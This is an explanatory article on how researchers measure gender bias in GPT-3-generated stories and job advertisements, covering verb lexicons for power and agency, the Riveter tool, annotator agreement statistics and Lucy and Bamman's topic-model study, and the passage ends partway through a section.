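# Measuring and Reducing Gender Bias in GPT-3's Stories and Job Advertisements

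## What gender bias in generated stories and job ads means

Gender bias in machine-written text is a systematic difference in how the text portrays women and men. Researchers have looked for it in the output of language models, programs that produce text one word at a time, and especially in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The bias is easy to see when every engineer in a set of stories is a man, but it can also take the less obvious form of different verbs for women and men. *To Prefer or to Choose?* (Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2022) contrasts "She accepted her future" with "He chose his future".

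A reader infers from the first sentence that someone or something else decided the woman's future and she went along with it, and from the second that the man had options and caused the outcome himself. The bias appears when women do the accepting and men do the choosing across thousands of texts. Neither sentence is biased by itself, since stories need characters who accept things, and neither praises or blames anyone.

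### Agency and power

Agency is how far a text shows a person as active, deciding and moving events forward. Power is how much authority or control a text gives one person over another person or a situation. Much of the work on generated text takes these ideas from a study of film scripts, *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), in which paid online workers labeled about 2,000 verbs. In the study's terms, the agent is the one who performs the verb's action, and the theme is the one who receives it. Agency concerns only the agent. For example, someone who "determines" things seems more decisive than someone who "experiences" them. Power is a relation between the agent and the theme. If X dominates Y, X has control over Y, but if X honors Y, the writer implies that Y is more important.

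A character's power can change while his agency stays the same. Sap and colleagues compare "He implored the tribunal to show mercy" with "He demanded the tribunal show mercy". The man acts in both sentences and wants the same thing, but imploring puts him below the tribunal, while demanding claims authority over it.

Agency and power are loosely correlated across verbs. Stahl and colleagues compared the two labels in the film researchers' verb list and found a Kendall's tau of 0.30, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely. Some of that correlation probably comes from the definitions, because the 2017 wording for high agency includes the word "powerful". A finding about agency is therefore weak evidence about power, and vice versa.

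### What head counts, job titles and tone leave out

Counting women is the simplest way to measure gender in stories, but it can be badly misleading. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in five. By that count, the models favored women. But the order of occupations in the stories, from most male to most female, matched people's stereotypes about jobs more closely than it matched real employment figures.

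Film critics use a slightly more detailed measure, the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two named women talk to each other about something other than a man. Sap and colleagues point out that *Frozen* passes, although in their analysis of the plot summary only one of its two heroines, Elsa, scores high on both agency and power. Her sister Anna scores much lower on both.

Checking which jobs characters hold is a more direct way to measure stereotypes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that the model was more likely to follow 83% of 388 occupations with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. That skew is large, but it doesn't measure what characters do in those jobs. For example, a story can make a woman a surgeon but have her wait throughout for a male colleague's decision.

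Tone fails as a measure of gender bias for a different reason. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that stereotypes can be positive or neutral in sentiment as well as negative, and they give benevolent sexism as an example. Software that scores sentiment would rate "She was a gentle nurse whom everyone adored" highly. It would give a thousand similar sentences the same high rating even if every gentle nurse were a woman and every surgeon a man.

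### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually explain why bias matters in stories about fictional people by distinguishing two kinds of harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) sets out this distinction in a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology. A system causes representational harm when it portrays a social group in a demeaning or less favorable way, or fails to recognize that the group exists. It causes allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly.

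Stories mainly raise concerns about representational harm. The concern is the cumulative effect of the portrayals, since one story about a woman accepting her future does not deprive a real woman of a salary. Corvi and colleagues hold that a text does representational harm when it helps to entrench a social hierarchy, whether or not it changes a given reader's beliefs. Representational harms may also contribute to allocational ones over time. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes them as often leading to allocational harms, while holding that they also do damage in their own right.

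It is easier to claim that stereotypes lead to lost income than to measure the effect. In the 2020 survey, 30 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm as reason enough for concern and saying plainly who suffers it and how.

Job advertisements can cause both representational and allocational harm. Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) took the title of *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* from a GPT-3 ad that began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed". English speakers say "handsome" mostly of men, so the ad implies that carpentry is men's work, which is a representational harm. If women who read it decide not to apply, they lose a chance at the job, which is an allocational harm. The study scored the ads' wording and did not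 observe applicants, so its argument about allocational harm relies on earlier research into how people respond to ads.

A measured difference does not by itself establish either kind of harm. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) analyzed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 recent models. They found that words linked to agency were 8.5% more frequent in stories for a son than in stories for a daughter, while communal words, about warmth and caring for others, were 6.7% less frequent. They take this as evidence that the stories differ in stereotyped ways, but they say word counts cannot settle whether the stories also narrow what a girl can imagine doing. Their results also show that gender differences in generated stories persist in models newer than GPT-3.

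### How the models produce text

A language model continues a prompt, the text that a user gives it. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore lead to different stories. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, gave GPT-3 a sentence about Douloti, a character in Mahasweta Devi's book of fiction *Imaginary Maps*. One continuation referred to Douloti as "he" and another as "she".

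Temperature controls how varied the sampled words are. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.40, and ignore all other words. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, they become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, and about 0.69 and 0.31 after it. At 0.2, they end up at about 0.88 and 0.12. Lowering the temperature therefore exaggerates any leaning the model already has, so two studies of the same model at very different temperatures could report different shares of men. The two GPT-3 studies used similar temperatures, 0.9 for the stories and 1 for the job ads, so this should make little difference between them.

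Raising the temperature increases creativity less than people often suggest. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found only a weak link between higher temperature and novelty in stories, along with some loss of coherence. The effect may be even smaller in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested several versions of the OLMo model at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and only one, a version trained on example responses, produced appreciably more varied stories as the temperature rose.

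Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, so that its continuations resemble those texts more closely. Developers also use it to make models follow instructions. The original GPT-3 continued text, so a request for a story might produce a story or more requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on people's judgments of which answers were better. The resulting InstructGPT models kept the same architecture but followed requests more reliably.

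This kind of training may also alter gender patterns. In the occupation experiment, GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, made 82% of its main characters men, while the newer models mostly wrote about women. Chen and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, but GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Because such differences may affect gender patterns, a result about the original GPT-3 does not necessarily apply to a model that follows instructions. Lucy and Bamman used the original, called davinci, while Borchers and colleagues used a Davinci version adapted to natural-language requests.

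Researchers can no longer rerun either study on the same model through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci models. Models that customers had fine-tuned from GPT-3 by the method of the time shut down the same day. The replacement for the old base models, described on OpenAI's *davinci-002* page, also had no instruction training, but it was a different model, and its shutdown date, September 28, 2026, has also passed. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so there is no public copy.

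Other researchers can check the published code and rescore any texts that the original teams saved, but they cannot generate new GPT-3 stories to see whether the results hold. Running the same procedure on a current model is useful, but it only tests whether that model shows the same pattern. Even this is becoming harder for the fine-tuning experiments, because from January 6, 2027, OpenAI will no longer let its remaining self-service customers start new fine-tuning jobs.

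### Why most studies use two genders

Most of these studies sort people into women and men only, and several of the research teams apologize for this. Sap and colleagues write that gender lies on a spectrum, but that their data did not allow a finer treatment. Stahl and colleagues also cite a lack of data, and wanted results comparable with earlier work. Borchers and colleagues used two categories because GPT-3 never gave a non-binary answer when they asked it for the gender of people in various jobs, 1,000 times per job. They call this a problematic bias in itself.

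Stories also pose a technical obstacle, because researchers have to infer a character's gender from pronouns, titles and names. Lucy and Bamman warn that the software for linking pronouns to characters handles non-binary pronouns poorly. When a character has both "he" and "she" in one story, their method cannot tell a gender-fluid character from a software error. The findings therefore cover only characters whom a text marks as feminine or masculine. A comparison of women with men also cannot detect the omission of non-binary characters, one of the representational harms in the definition above, because the result is the same whether a model includes them or not.

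### The order of work

Researchers studying this kind of bias first choose which texts to examine. Even those with no special interest in fiction often choose stories because, as *Neutrality Bites* (2026) argues, stories can expose assumptions that stay hidden in narrower tasks such as reviewing job applications. The researchers then identify each character's gender or, for a job ad, decide which words to treat as masculine or feminine. Finally, they score the texts, often by looking words up in a list.

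The comparison that follows must use stories with matching prompts. If the prompts about women were set in kitchens and those about men in parliaments, a gap in the characters' power might come from the settings. Lucy and Bamman therefore pair stories generated from the same prompt, such as the Douloti sentence, where GPT-3 made the character a woman in one story and a man in the other. A consistent gap across many such pairs is hard to attribute to the prompts.

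It makes sense to reword the prompt, fine-tune the model or rewrite the finished sentences only after that, and then to score the texts again. The second scoring needs a different measure from the one that guided the intervention. Borchers and colleagues used a single word-based score both to pick the least biased real ads for fine-tuning and to judge the ads that the fine-tuned model wrote. A model trained on ads with few words from a list will tend to produce ads with few of those words, even if bias in other wording stays the same. The researchers acknowledge this problem and ask for checks against independent measures.

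## Scoring verbs for power and agency

Researchers ask people to judge each verb once, then use software to apply the resulting list to any number of texts, because tens of thousands of stories are too many to judge sentence by sentence. Each entry in the list is a connotation frame, a record of what a verb implies about its agent and theme. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) introduced the idea with the example "x violated y". A writer who uses this verb casts x as an antagonist and y as a victim, and implies that y is valuable and that the event distressed y.

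Those first frames covered feelings, value and effects. Sap and colleagues added power and agency in 2017, and Lucy and Bamman later used that verb list to choose some of their GPT-3 prompts.

### How the verbs got their labels

Sap and colleagues took verbs that occur often in film scripts and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. Three workers judged each verb. The workers labeled about 2,000 verbs for agency and 1,700 for power. The power list has only transitive verbs, which take an object, because power is a relation between two parties.

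The workers saw placeholders instead of people, as in "X rescued Y". If they had read "He rescued her", their ideas about men and women could have affected the labels, and some of the bias measured with the lexicon would then have come from the lexicon itself. Placeholders remove the obvious gender cue, although a worker can still picture a man as X in "X dominates Y". Placeholders also remove the rest of the sentence, and many of the lexicon's errors come from this missing context.

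The workers rated each verb's agency as high, moderate or low. "Wait" is low, as in "The princess waited for her prince". For power, they chose whether the agent, the theme or neither has more. "Dominate" and "demand" give the agent more power, and "honor" and "implore" give the theme more. The published notation for these two cases is power(AG>TH) and power(AG<TH).

A verb can score high on one scale and low on the other. "Amuse" has high agency but gives power to the person being amused, perhaps because people who amuse others are trying to please them. "Know" has low agency but gives power to the person who knows.

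Most verbs in the finished lexicon have the positive label, with 72.8% giving power to the agent and 78.1% having high agency. The remaining verbs are split about evenly between the other two labels. This probably reflects English more than the workers, since the subject of a transitive verb is usually doing something to somebody.

### How far the workers agreed

Sap and colleagues measured agreement among the workers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.67.

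Two workers gave a verb exactly the same label 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. Those figures rise to 96% and 94% if a middle label counts as agreeing with either side. Sap and colleagues conclude that the workers rarely disagreed strongly, and that much of the difficulty was in choosing between a neutral label and a positive or negative one.

Much of the agreement in the higher figures could have arisen by chance. Under the lenient rule, two workers picking labels at random, in the proportions of the finished lexicon, would have counted as agreeing about 80% of the time on power and 83% on agency. The workers clearly did better, at roughly 95%.

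A low alpha can also understate agreement. When nearly all answers are the same, chance agreement is so high that even careful workers can barely beat it. In an extreme case from *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026), annotators judged whether software had found the right subject in a set of Japanese sentences. They agreed on 96% of the items, but alpha was −0.02. The skew toward positive labels probably lowered the lexicon's alphas too, though by less.

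The label of a single verb is therefore weak evidence, especially if the label is positive and could easily have been neutral. Random labeling errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verbs, but errors that affect women and men differently do not.

### From verbs to characters

The lexicon scores verbs, but researchers want scores for characters. They get from one to the other in six steps:

1. Parse each sentence, which means working out its grammatical structure.
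2. Link pronouns and other references to characters, so that "she" and "Clara" count as the same person. This is called coreference resolution.
3. Find the agent and the theme of each verb, usually its subject and its direct object.
4. Reduce the verb to its dictionary form and look up its labels.
5. Add up the scores for each character. High agency adds 1 to the agent's agency, and low agency subtracts 1. For power, the favored party gains 1 and the other loses 1. Neutral labels add nothing.
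6. Normalize the totals, for example by dividing them by the number of verbs that contributed.

Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023) released *Riveter*, a Python package that carries out these steps so that researchers without programming expertise can use the lexicon. It also shows which verbs contributed most to a character's score.

Here is the procedure on four invented sentences, with labels from the published lexicon.

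| Sentence | Labels of the verb | Clara's agency | Daniel's agency | Clara's power | Daniel's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara waited for Daniel. | low agency | −1 | | | |
| He amused her. | high agency, power to theme | | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| She trapped him. | high agency, power to agent | +1 | | +1 | −1 |
| She asked him for the money. | high agency, power to theme | +1 | | −1 | +1 |
| Total | | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
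| Average per scored verb | | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In the first sentence, Daniel comes after "for" and is not a direct object, so the verb has no theme and nobody gains or loses power. In the second, Daniel amuses Clara, but Clara gains power. The two characters have the same agency total, but Daniel's average is three times as high because his point comes from one verb and Clara's is spread over three. Daniel therefore has more agency and less power than Clara, which a single combined score would hide.

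The averages also depend on whether the analyst includes themes, which Riveter gives an agency score of zero. Including them lowers Clara's average agency from 0.33 to 0.25 and Daniel's from 1.00 to 0.33, so most of the gap disappears. Neither choice is wrong, but scores from studies that choose differently aren't comparable.

Agency scores need to be normalized by verb count because most labels are positive. Subtracting the share of low-agency verbs from the share of high-agency verbs gives an average of about 0.68 points per verb. With an average mix of verbs, a character with 100 verbs would score about 68 points and a character with 40 would score about 27. If a story uses more verbs for men than for women, unnormalized totals will make the men look more active.

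Even after averaging, a power score partly measures how often a character is a subject instead of an object. A typical verb adds about 0.59 to its agent's power and subtracts the same amount from its theme's, so a character who is the agent four times out of five will average about 0.36 even if the verbs are ordinary. A gender difference in how often characters are subjects may be a real form of bias, but researchers can measure it without a lexicon, and they should check how much of a power gap remains after accounting for it.

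### Tests on films and on stories with known ranks

Sap and colleagues first tried the lexicon on 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters whose gender they could identify from names and words such as "duchess". Only 34.6% of the characters were women. The researchers scored the verbs that had each character as their agent in the narration, which describes what characters do. They then used these scores to predict a character's gender with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with another quantity. The regression held the amount of text constant.

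They coded men as 0 and women as 1, so a negative coefficient means that characters with a larger share of verbs carrying that label were less likely to be women. The coefficient was −0.951 for high agency and −0.468 for verbs that give the agent power. Each coefficient is the change in log-odds when the share of those verbs rises by one standard deviation. Suppose a character has a 34.6% chance of being a woman. A rise of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs would lower that chance to about 17%, and the same rise in verbs that give the agent power would lower it to about 25%. The coefficient for low agency was positive, at 0.277, which would raise the chance to about 41%.

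In the narration, women and men did not differ significantly on the fourth label, which covers verbs that give power to the theme, such as "implore" and "honor". The power gap there came from men more often being the subject of verbs like "dominate". In dialogue, women's lines contained more verbs that give power to the theme, and the other three differences appeared too.

The power gap in *Pride and Prejudice* arises differently. When Antoniak and colleagues ran Riveter on the novel, feminine pronouns appeared in high-power positions about as often as masculine ones, but more often in low-power positions, for example as the subject of "hear". A single power score would make the novel and the films look alike. Reporting each label separately is therefore useful, especially before trying to reduce a gap, because the remedy depends on which verbs cause it.

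Sap and colleagues present the film study partly as a validation of the lexicon, but it isn't enough on its own. They found the bias they expected, which supports the lexicon only if we already believe that films have that bias. Their evidence from dialogue helps somewhat because it doesn't use the verb list. Men's lines had more commands, and women's had more hedges, such as "maybe".

Riveter reports a cleaner test, in which the researchers decided in advance which characters should have more power. They listed 32 unequal pairs, such as doctor and patient or boss and employee, and asked GPT-3.5 for three short stories about each. After removing badly formatted results, they had 85 stories. The higher-ranking characters had an average power score of 0.265, significantly above the lower-ranking characters' 0.036 in a statistical test. Some of the pairs are debatable, since the list ranks an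 artist above a critic, but such mistakes would make the expected difference harder to find. The lexicon can evidently detect a large difference in power across a few dozen stories.

Verb scoring is much less reliable for a single story. In one, an interviewer named Paul scored 0.07 and the applicant, Emily, scored 0.25. Antoniak and colleagues trace this to the sentence where Paul thanks Emily and wishes her luck, since "thank" and "wish" both give power to the theme, here Emily. They take the result as a sign that the method picks up more than the assigned roles. It could equally be a mistake, because Paul is being polite at the end of an interview, and in the same story he decides to offer her the job.

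### Where the lookup goes wrong

As the Paul and Emily example shows, the basic weakness of the approach is that a verb has the same label wherever it occurs. Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019), in *Contextual Affective Analysis*, compare "The hero deserves appellation" with "The boy deserves punishment". Readers infer that the writer approves of the hero and disapproves of the boy, but a list has only one entry for "deserve". They also contrast a woman physically pushing a man away with a movement that might figuratively "push society" to find better words.

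Body parts cause a stranger version of this problem. Neugarten (2025), in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, found that Riveter scored "He shakes his head" twice. The man gained power as the one who shakes, and his head lost power as the thing shaken. The two scores canceled out only because Riveter had linked "his head" to the same character. If it had treated the head as a separate character, the man would have gained power over it.

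None of the six steps accounts for negation, so "Clara never obeyed him" gets the same low agency score as "Clara obeyed him", even though the first describes defiance. A writer who tried to make women more independent by saying they did not obey orders could lower their scores.

In a passive sentence, the theme is the grammatical subject. Given "Clara was trapped by Daniel", a program that treats every subject as an agent will score Clara as the one who trapped someone. A program that counts only active subjects and direct objects will skip her, so she will lose no power for being trapped. Field and colleagues avoid both errors by treating passive subjects as themes.

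The published lists covered fewer than 30% of the verbs in Field and colleagues' collection of news articles. The power list also leaves out intransitive verbs, and no verb list can score adjectives or nouns. "Clara was in charge" therefore adds nothing to the power score, although it clearly describes her as having power. Missing words distort comparisons between men and women most if they are unevenly distributed, for example if a model expresses men's authority through verbs and women's through job titles.

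Errors in the earlier steps also matter. When Field and colleagues read ten articles by hand, they found 28 people or organizations that appeared at least three times, while their software found four. Linking pronouns gets harder as texts get longer, so Neugarten left out stories longer than 10,000 words. In a story about a woman and a man, most mistakes would be harmless, but linking a pronoun to the wrong person attributes an action to the wrong gender.

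High agency also doesn't imply a favorable portrayal. Field and colleagues studied coverage of the #MeToo movement, in which many women publicly accused powerful men of sexual harassment. New York's former attorney general, who had resigned after such accusations, ranked among the people with the most power and agency, but also among those portrayed most negatively. A woman who traps and dominates people in a story will score high on both scales, so closing a gap in agency doesn't necessarily give women better roles.

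Conversely, a stereotype can raise a woman's score. The lexicon counts "smile" as high agency. In Neugarten's fan fiction about the Greek gods Hades and Persephone, Persephone smiles 119 times under her various names and Hades smiles 68 times. Neugarten concluded from examples that most of the smiles expressed happiness rather than deference, so the label may be reasonable there. But in stories where women smile to please others, the label would make a stereotype look like evidence against bias. More data wouldn't fix that, because the error always raises the same gender's score.

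Two checks by hand give some idea of how often the scores are right:

- Neugarten judged the scores for one 551-word story and accepted 89% of those for agency but only 57% of those for power. It was a deliberately hard case, full of metaphor, and there was only one judge.
- Xia and Gomez-Zara had three native speakers judge 50 English examples from Wikipedia articles about wars. The lexicon matched their combined judgment 68% of the time for power and 64% for agency.

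Some of those matches must be due to chance, since most labels are positive. But the three people in the second check also found the task hard. They all gave the same answer on only 72% of the examples for power and 70% for agency, so even a perfect lexicon could not have matched all three on every example.

### Scoring verbs in context

Field and colleagues address several of these problems by predicting a label for each occurrence of a verb, a method they call contextual affective analysis. It relies on ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each occurrence of a word into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers depend on the surrounding sentence, so "push" gets different embeddings in "She pushed him away" and in a sentence about pushing society to change.

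The researchers collected every occurrence of each labeled verb in their articles and averaged its embeddings. The average represents the verb's general meaning, which is what workers judged when they saw only X and Y. They then trained a classifier to predict the lexicon's label from this average, applied it to individual occurrences, including those of verbs not in the lexicon, and averaged the results for each person. This method handles verbs with multiple senses and verbs missing from the lexicon, and it also lets the researchers score intransitive verbs for power.

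The best evidence that context matters comes from sentiment rather than power or agency. Rashkin and colleagues' workers judged verbs in short sentences, such as the two about deserving. When Field and colleagues pooled all judgments of a verb, alpha was 0.28 for sentiment toward the agent and 0.20 for sentiment toward the theme. When they treated each sentence separately, alpha rose to 0.40 and 0.34. Much of the apparent disagreement between workers therefore came from differences between sentences. The same is probably true of power and agency, but nobody can check this with the 2017 labels, because the workers who gave them never saw the verbs in sentences.

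To test the power scores, the researchers had two people read 30 articles and rank the people and organizations in them from least to most powerful. They measured how often each method picked the more powerful of a pair. The contextual method was right 71.4% of the time. The ordinary lexicon was right 57.1% of the time, slightly less often than simply choosing whichever name appeared more (59.1%).

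This result counts against the lexicon, but the test had only 49 comparisons. The contextual method got about 35 right and the lexicon about 28, a difference of about seven. The two readers also found power hard to rank. One consistently placed institutions such as *The New York Times* near the top, while the other placed them near the bottom. Field and colleagues call for further evaluation.

Classifiers that use context also have drawbacks. With a list, anyone can see which verbs produced a score and dispute them, as with "thank" and "smile" above. A classifier doesn't show why it labeled one "push" differently from another. It also learns the workers' mistakes, because it is trained on their labels. Neugarten prefers Riveter for its transparency but acknowledges that a large language model might be more accurate. The sentence-level classifiers that Stahl and colleagues trained for rewriting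 involve the same trade-off.

### Recent uses of the lexicon

Despite its weaknesses, the 2017 lexicon remains in use, and the University of Washington's *Power and Agency in films* page offers it for download. Researchers have applied it or related lists to texts including school textbooks, child welfare notes and Japanese light novels. *A Computational Reading of a Birth Stories Community* (Antoniak, 2019) used a list of this kind on people's accounts of giving birth. The baby usually had the least power, which is reassuringly obvious. More surprisingly, the narrators gave themselves very little power, while midwives and doulas, who support people during labor, had a lot.

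Neugarten scored 745 fan fiction stories, about 1.5 million words, and found that masculine characters had higher power and agency than feminine ones. Hades abducts Persephone in many older versions of their myth, and he still had more power than her in the fan fiction. But most differences between them in individual verbs were small, and both gained and lost power through much the same verbs.

Xia and Gomez-Zara used an adapted version of Riveter on Wikipedia articles about 158 wars in 20 languages, after translating the articles into English. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions gave their own side more power than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less. Across the 20 languages, the power gap had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the share of battles that a language's own side had won. Some differences between languages remained after the researchers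 controlled for the outcomes, but the scores don't measure national bias alone, because verbs such as "defeat" describe events as well as attitudes.

The same ambiguity affects any study of texts about real events, including the #MeToo articles. It is less of a problem for stories that a language model invents. The model produces the events as well as the verbs, so if women keep losing in those stories, accurate reporting of real events can't explain the pattern.

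## Measuring GPT-3's stories

Lucy and Bamman had GPT-3 write about 108,000 stories and looked for gender differences in the stories' topics and in the words describing their main characters. Stories about women focused more on family and feelings, while stories about men focused more on politics and war. The words describing women also scored as less powerful. The researchers used the film study's verb lexicon only to choose some of the prompts, not to compute these scores.

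### Prompts from novels

Each prompt was a single sentence from one of 402 contemporary English-language works of fiction. They included bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners, fiction from around the world and books from the Black Book Interactive Project, which collects African American novels.

The researchers found the main characters with BookNLP, a program for analyzing literary texts. They counted characters as main characters if they were among the 2% mentioned most often in the book and had at least 50 mentions. They kept only sentences of narration that named one character and had no pronouns such as "he" or "her", which would reveal the character's gender. This left 2,154 characters, with ten randomly chosen sentences for each.

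GPT-3 continued each sentence five times at a temperature of 0.9, producing 107,700 stories. They contain about 161 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), an average of about 1,500 per story.

To compare GPT-3's stories with human writing, the researchers took the passage that follows each prompt sentence in the original book and cut it to the average length of GPT-3's stories from that prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, because the novelist already knew the character, while GPT-3 had only one sentence to work from. GPT-3's training data probably also included some of these books, so a few of its stories may partly reproduce the originals.

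### Working out each character's gender

The researchers inferred gender from the finished text in three steps:

1. If at least 75% of a character's pronouns were feminine, they labeled the character feminine. They did the same for masculine pronouns.
2. If a character had no pronouns, they looked for a gendered honorific, such as "Mrs." or "Mr."
3. If there was no honorific either, they looked up the name in records of American births from 1990 to 2019. At least 90% of the babies with that name had to be of one gender.

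The 75% threshold allows for some mistakes by the software that links pronouns to characters. A character with six feminine pronouns and two masculine ones just qualifies as feminine, while one with five and three belongs to neither group. The researchers labeled characters separately in each GPT-3 story, because the same character could be a woman in one story and a man in the next. For each book character, they pooled the pronouns from all the excerpts.

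Of the 734,560 characters in the stories and excerpts, 48.3% had no pronouns, so they were labeled by honorifics and names or not at all. Many of these are presumably minor characters mentioned only once. Most main characters were labeled by their pronouns, so comparisons between main characters are more reliable than any count of all characters.

The name records fit some of these books poorly. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) warn in *Bad Seeds* that researchers often apply American population data to texts that aren't American. Recent records could also mislabel an Ashley in a novel set in the 1860s, because Ashley used to be a man's name, but almost all the American babies who received it after 1990 were girls.

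Lucy and Bamman acknowledge that pronoun-linking software also makes gender-biased mistakes. If it links "he" to a general more readily than "she", generals will look more masculine than they are in the stories, and some of the measured stereotyping could come from the software rather than from GPT-3.

Both GPT-3's stories and the book excerpts had more masculine characters than feminine ones. The gap was slightly smaller when the main character was a woman, and it remained when the researchers counted only characters with pronouns, who are likely to have larger roles. This result does not hold for newer models that follow instructions, which mostly make their main characters women.

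### Matched stories

To rule out differences between prompts, Lucy and Bamman found prompts that had led to at least one story with a feminine main character and at least one with a masculine one. They paired these stories at random and repeated their analyses on this subset of 7,334 stories. They included only characters with gendered pronouns and left out those whose gender they had inferred from a name.

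The two Douloti stories are an example of a pair. In the masculine story, the character doesn't care to understand, and knowing the facts is enough for him. In the feminine story, the character notices another woman's sympathy, and the other woman goes back to her mending. A difference like this could easily be due to chance in a single pair, but not if it recurs across thousands of stories.

Matched stories are not a representative sample of the whole collection, because they come mostly from prompts that leave the character's gender open. If GPT-3 makes a character a woman half the time, five stories will include both genders about 94% of the time. If it makes the character a woman only 1% of the time, as it might with a sergeant named John, the figure falls to about 5%. The matched results therefore apply best to characters with unfamiliar or ambiguous names. They provide little evidence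 of how GPT-3 would write a character who was clearly a woman from the first line.

Matching also doesn't show whether the character's gender or the story's content came first. A story may mention soldiers before any pronoun for the main character, and the soldiers may then make "he" more likely. That would still be a stereotyped association between men and war, but the character's gender wouldn't have caused the war scene. To isolate the effect of gender, researchers have to fix it in the prompt. Muthukumarana and colleagues did this with newer models by describing the listener as a daughter or a son, which fixes the listener's gender but not the character's.

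### What the stories were about

To compare subject matter, Lucy and Bamman used topic modeling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. Their method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The program adjusts both until they fit the words in the collection well. For example, "soldier", "enemy" and "camp" often occur together, so they get high probabilities in the same topic, and a story full of such words gets a large share of that topic. People then read the most probable words in each topic and give it a name.

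The researchers asked for 50 topics and removed character names first, since otherwise a topic might simply have collected the cast of one book. They then calculated a difference score for each topic:

difference = P(topic given feminine) − P(topic given masculine)

The first term is the topic's average share of stories with a feminine main character, and the second is its average share of stories with a masculine one. If the family topic made up 5.4% of the first group and 4.0% of the second (invented figures), its score would be 0.054 − 0.040 = 0.014. A positive score means the topic is more common in the first group.

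These six topics had the largest differences:

| Topic | Some of its most probable words | All stories | Matched stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, feel | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Family | baby, sister, child, mom | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, eyes | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government, president | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, soldiers, enemy, battle | −0.008 | −0.006 |
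| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | −0.008 | −0.004 |

In the matched stories, the gender difference for family is half as large, and the difference for politics shrinks by more than half. Much of the original difference in those two topics therefore probably came from the prompts, although the matched stories also have more ambiguous characters. The differences for appearance and war change much less.

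Topic scores from all stories and from matched stories had a correlation of 0.91, and the topics that leaned toward women in one set almost always did so in the other. But correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the differences. It would be exactly 1 even if matching had cut every difference in half, and the table shows that most of the differences did shrink.

The correlation with the book excerpts was 0.84. GPT-3 gave women and men much the same subjects as the novelists did, as one would expect from a model that learned from human writing. Part of the similarity must come from the prompts, which are also the opening sentences of the excerpts. The correlation also doesn't measure whether GPT-3 exaggerates the novelists' stereotypes. It would be 1 even if every gap in GPT-3's stories were twice as wide as in the books.

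#### How large the differences are

All six differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing many topics, but with this many stories, even a tiny difference would be significant. Suppose that 50,000 stories have feminine main characters and 50,000 have masculine ones, and that a topic's share varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a correction for 50 topics, a difference of about 0.001, or one or two words in an average story, would be significant.

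The measured differences are several times larger than that. Still, a difference of 0.014 is only about 20 words in a 1,500-word story, and few readers would notice it in a single story. But with 50 topics, the average topic takes up only 2% of a story, so a change of 1.4 percentage points could be large for an individual topic. The paper reports the differences but not the averages behind them, so readers can't tell whether family was slightly more common in stories about women or twice as common.

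The stories are also not fully independent, because five start from each sentence and fifty feature each character. A test that treats them as 107,700 independent observations will overstate the certainty of the results.

Some topics also contain gendered words, which can skew the comparison. "Woman", "girl" and "women" are among the most probable words in the appearance topic, so a story that keeps calling its heroine "the woman" will get a larger share of that topic even if it never mentions her looks. "Sister" and "mom" may do the same for family, and "men" for war. Matching can't remove this effect, because the stories themselves contain the gendered words. The top words for politics and machines aren't gendered, so the differences in those topics are easier to interpret, although the politics difference is the smallest in the matched stories. The largest difference of all is in the life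 topic, but its words are too general to be much evidence about stereotypes.

#### Whether a topic in the prompt lasts

Lucy and Bamman also tested whether GPT-3 would stay on a topic that the prompt introduced. They selected prompts in which the topic model assigned family or politics a share above 0.15, a cutoff they chose by reading examples. These prompts usually contained at least one word from the topic.

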